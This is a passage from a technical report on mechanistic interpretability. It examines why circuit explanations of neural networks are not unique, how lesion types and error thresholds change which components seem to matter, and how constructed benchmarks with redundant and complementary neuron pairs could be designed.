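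They then tried to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. XOR allows many readings. For example, it is true if at least one input is 1 but not both, or equivalently, if the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. They counted a reading as valid if they could divide each neuron's activity into a range for 0 and a range for 1 that matched its assigned gate. The average circuit had 536 valid readings.

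They also searched in the other direction. They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when the neurons' activity was swapped between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and the search found 159 ways of matching them to the network.

Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

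A network can have many valid circuits even when its components' roles are certain. In the eight-component example, 12 of the 256 subsets score 13 on their own. Each contains C, T, S1, S2 and at least one of R1 and R2, while D and N are each optional. Only two of the 12 are minimal, one with R1 and one with R2. A benchmark that counted only R1 as part of the circuit would penalise a method for finding R2 instead. But there is only one table of the damage from every possible lesion, and both minimal circuits can be derived from it.

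The objection is therefore more serious for tests of which circuit or algorithm a network uses than for tests of component roles. Once the experimenter has chosen the type of lesion and the measure of damage, there is only one right answer to how much the network loses without R1 and R2.

Méloux and colleagues accept that having several explanations may be harmless if the aim is only to predict or control the network. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough for anyone who wants a single explanation. Sparsity did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

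### Two GPT-2 circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their search learns a mask over the model's roughly 32,500 connections and keeps a small set with which the model can still choose the right name when all the others are set to zero. After finding one such circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

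The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. Both chose the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Another circuit had three connections, and the researchers could leave out any one of them and still find a good circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model normally has many mechanisms for the same task, and they criticise benchmarks built on compiled networks for assuming only one. The two circuits are good evidence that a search can return very different answers, but weaker evidence about how GPT-2 normally works. Each circuit ran with about 96 per cent of the connections switched off, and the search may have assembled it from parts that do not work together in the intact model. The accuracy test also requires only that the right name score higher than the wrong one, by any margin.

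Although each circuit is enough on its own to produce the behaviour, the two do not back each other up as R1 and R2 do. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names. When they removed the second instead, it fell to 45.8 per cent.

The likely explanations are that the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or that the connections outside a circuit push the output towards the wrong name once that circuit is removed. The search also favoured circuits whose removal does damage, so this pattern is partly a product of the method.

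### How the type of lesion changes the circuit

Even a fixed circuit can get very different scores. The researchers who mapped GPT-2's name circuit by hand set the heads outside it to their average activity, and reported that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's margin for the right name.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways. The score rose when they replaced individual connections instead of whole heads, in one version to a median well above 100 per cent. It fell when they used activity from another prompt instead of the average, or ignored the word positions at which each head is supposed to work. Some versions gave scores below zero, which means the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one. Averaging each prompt's percentage also gave a higher score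 than calculating one percentage from the average margins. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination of such choices.

The compiled fraction program, which calculates what share of the symbols so far are an x, shows why the choice between zeroing a connection and replacing its activity matters. One connection carries each symbol's position to the attention head. Setting it to zero destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Replacing its activity with activity from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same for every input, so under this test the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit.

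An earlier study tested three search methods that swap activity between inputs, but judged them against the circuit for zero lesions. All three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections directly and compared all three with the circuit for swaps instead. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same disagreement occurs in trained networks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the margin for the right answer by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions.

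But replacing these neurons' activity with values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because that activity hardly varied between questions. The answer depends on a nearly constant signal from the neurons, and there is no sign that they carry information about a particular city.

The search method can affect which components end up in a circuit more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two attribution methods to find circuits for six tasks in five language models. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. The overlap was 0.56 between circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks.

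### How the tolerated error changes the roles

Many tests ask only whether the model's answer changes. This can create interactions that are not there. Suppose neurons A and B each add 2 points to the margin for the right answer. Losing either costs 2 points and losing both costs 4, so J is zero. Now suppose we count damage as 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't:

| Margin in the intact model | Damage from losing A | From losing B | From losing both | J |
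|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same two neurons look complementary when the margin is 1, redundant when it is 3 and irrelevant when it is 5.

Yavuz's second experiment shows how this affects a real demonstration. The interpretability company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a large language model, which then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. The riddle takes two steps: identifying the main character (Simba), then the villain who killed his father (Scar). Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires.

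The experiment used similar two-step questions in three smaller models. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, overwrote their activity with values from the first step alone, and tested all 4,096 subsets. Overwriting all 12 made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. The smallest subset that changed the preference had one to eight neurons, depending on the case.

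In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. The pattern is consistent with small margins being easier to overturn. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact numbers need confirmation.

Disrupting either of two such subsets is enough to cause the damage, so they are not redundant in the way that R1 and R2 are, where keeping either one is enough to prevent the damage.

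### What exhaustive subset tests found

The second objection is that trained networks may not have such clean roles. Yavuz's measurements give this some support when damage is defined as the fall in margin rather than a change of answer. The interaction between two neurons has the same formula as J. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs, about 1 per cent, had an interaction clearly larger than the measurement noise.

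The effect of a subset was still typically about 0.8 times the sum of its neurons' separate effects, so many other pairs probably had small negative interactions that were hard to detect individually.

Yavuz selected six of the 12 neurons for having the largest single effects and the other six for having the next largest effects according to a gradient estimate. Both criteria would miss R1 and R2. Yavuz warns that the selection may have missed "purely synergistic" neurons, apparently meaning neurons that do damage only when lesioned together. This report calls such neurons redundant.

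Negative interactions were much more common in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*. The experiment used Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of individual cells. It tested eight groups of three features, with one feature each from an early, a middle and a later layer. Within each group, it removed the features one at a time, in pairs and all three together, and measured the effect on features near the end of the network.

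Among 5,000 such measurements, the effect of removing all three was smaller than the sum of the single effects in 94.1 per cent of cases, about equal in 5.8 per cent and larger in 0.14 per cent, or seven cases. (The word "exhaustive" in the title refers to another experiment, which removed features one at a time.)

The paper calls effects below the sum "redundancy" and effects above it "synergy". It concludes that the model has no gates that require several of these features at once. But the opposite follows from the definitions used here:

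| Group | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | The paper's term | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 0 | 3 | synergy | redundant |
| S1 and S2 | 6 | 3 | redundancy | complementary |

An "and" gate produces the kind of result that the paper found in 94.1 per cent of cases, so the experiment cannot rule out such gates. It is evidence against groups in which any one feature is enough, at least among the eight groups tested. The confusion probably arises because an interaction measured in value has the opposite sign to one measured in damage.

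The 94.1 per cent does not show that "and" gates are common either. Removing a feature in an early layer may already disrupt the input to the later ones, so the features may simply lie along one pathway. The calculation also ignores the direction of each effect:

ratio = |effect of removing all three| ÷ (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|)

Suppose removing A raises a target by 2, removing B lowers it by 2, and removing C does nothing. If these effects add up, removing all three leaves the target unchanged. The ratio is then 0 ÷ 4 = 0, so the case counts as below the sum even though the components don't interact. Additive effects cannot give a ratio above 1, so the measure is biased towards what the paper calls redundancy.

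### The six neurons linked to "an"

The best evidence for redundancy in a trained network comes from the six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help predict words after "an". *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* reports tests of all 64 subsets of these neurons on 100 prompts. Each neuron is in a different layer, so the table labels them by layer.

| Neurons removed | Mean KL divergence from the original prediction |
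|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together adds 0.59 to the divergence, while removing either alone adds at most 0.01. J is therefore almost +0.6, which indicates a redundant pair. But the roles are less clear-cut than those of R1 and R2. The neuron in layer 14 does more on its own than any of the others, yet removing it has little effect while the rest are working. It also does less alone than the whole group does, whereas R1 alone does everything that R1 and R2 do together.

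These tests began with nearly all the other neurons of the same type in the six layers already switched off, so they do not show each neuron's exact role in the intact model. In a separate test, removing only the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, so the rest of the model could not make up for losing all six.

Such groups explain only part of what the model does. The search found thousands of groups with up to 128 neurons each. For 10.3 per cent of new prompts, at least one group could account for the contribution of at least one layer. In a smaller comparison, groups with their neurons shuffled could do so for about 3 per cent. The search covered only the last position in each prompt and may have missed many groups, so the true share could be higher.

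### Graded and overlapping roles

InterpBench gives its networks more realistic weights, but a realistic test also needs less tidy roles. One way to make a role graded is to mix a gate with a plain sum. Let A and B be worth 3 points together, and let g be a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of their interaction:

graded redundant pair = (1 − g)·1.5·(A + B) + g·3·(A or B)

graded complementary pair = (1 − g)·1.5·(A + B) + g·3·(A and B)

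These are the original gates when g = 1, and the two components are additive when g = 0. In between, J is +3g for the redundant pair and −3g for the complementary one. A designer can reduce g step by step to find how strong an interaction has to be before a method detects it, which is more informative than a single pass or fail.

Components should also be able to belong to several groups. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of attention heads and neuron blocks overlapped heavily between tasks. With one of their search methods, lesioning a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than lesioning another task's circuit. For circuits made of individual neurons, which were much more task-specific, the difference was 29.4 points. But typically only 3.9 per cent of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples,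 compared with 88.6 per cent for heads and blocks.

A small formula shows what overlap does to an answer key:

score = 3·(X or R) + 3·(X and S)

X is redundant with R (J = +3) and complementary to S (J = −3). A test with only one label per component would mark one of these correct answers wrong, so the answer key should label pairs of components.

If the same two components feed both an OR gate and an AND gate, their interactions can cancel. The expression 3·(X or Y) + 3·(X and Y) always equals 3·X + 3·Y, which gives J = 0. To reveal the two gates, the network would need to send them to separate outputs.

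A method's reliability also depends on the share of pairs that interact. Suppose a method detects 90 per cent of interacting pairs but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If 20 per cent of all pairs interact, about 82 per cent of the flagged pairs are correct. If only 1 per cent interact, that figure falls to about 15 per cent. A method can therefore look reliable on a small network full of designed pairs but give mostly false alarms on a larger one where few pairs interact.

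In Tomaszewski's network, six of 276 pairs (2.2 per cent) interact by design, close to the 1 per cent in Yavuz's groups. But Mahdavi and colleagues found positive interactions in 14 per cent of random pairs in their fruit-fly simulation. These studies selected components and set thresholds differently, so none of them establishes a typical share of interacting pairs, and a good test would try several shares. Most of the remaining pairs in the test should also have small interactions rather than none, as they seem to in Yavuz's models.

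### Does failing an easy test count?

Defenders of constructed tests can accept much of this and still argue that a method that misses known structure in a simple network is unlikely to find unknown structure in a harder one. Failure on a simple network would then be informative even if success is not.

Single lesions are a good test of this argument. They give R1 and R2 a score of zero, and the six neurons in Llama scores close to zero. Discarding every neuron whose single lesion is harmless would therefore discard all six, although removing them together changes the prediction drastically. The same failure occurs in both networks because a single lesion, in any network, measures only the effect of removing one component while the others remain.

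Failure on a constructed network is strong evidence against a method only if the answer key matches what the method measures and the cause of the failure is not specific to that network. Three methods failed an easy test on the compiled fraction program because the answer key was based on a different type of lesion. Edge attribution patching may also have failed on InterpBench only because the networks have unusually small gradients.

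The constructed case can also be the harder one. Lesioning one member of an exactly redundant pair has no effect, but in a graded pair with g = 0.5, lesioning either member lowers performance by 0.75 points. A method that misses the exact pair may well find the graded one. Trained networks seem to contain both kinds. Ranking components by single lesions would find the two partly overlapping neuron blocks in GPT-2's year task but miss the six neurons in Llama.
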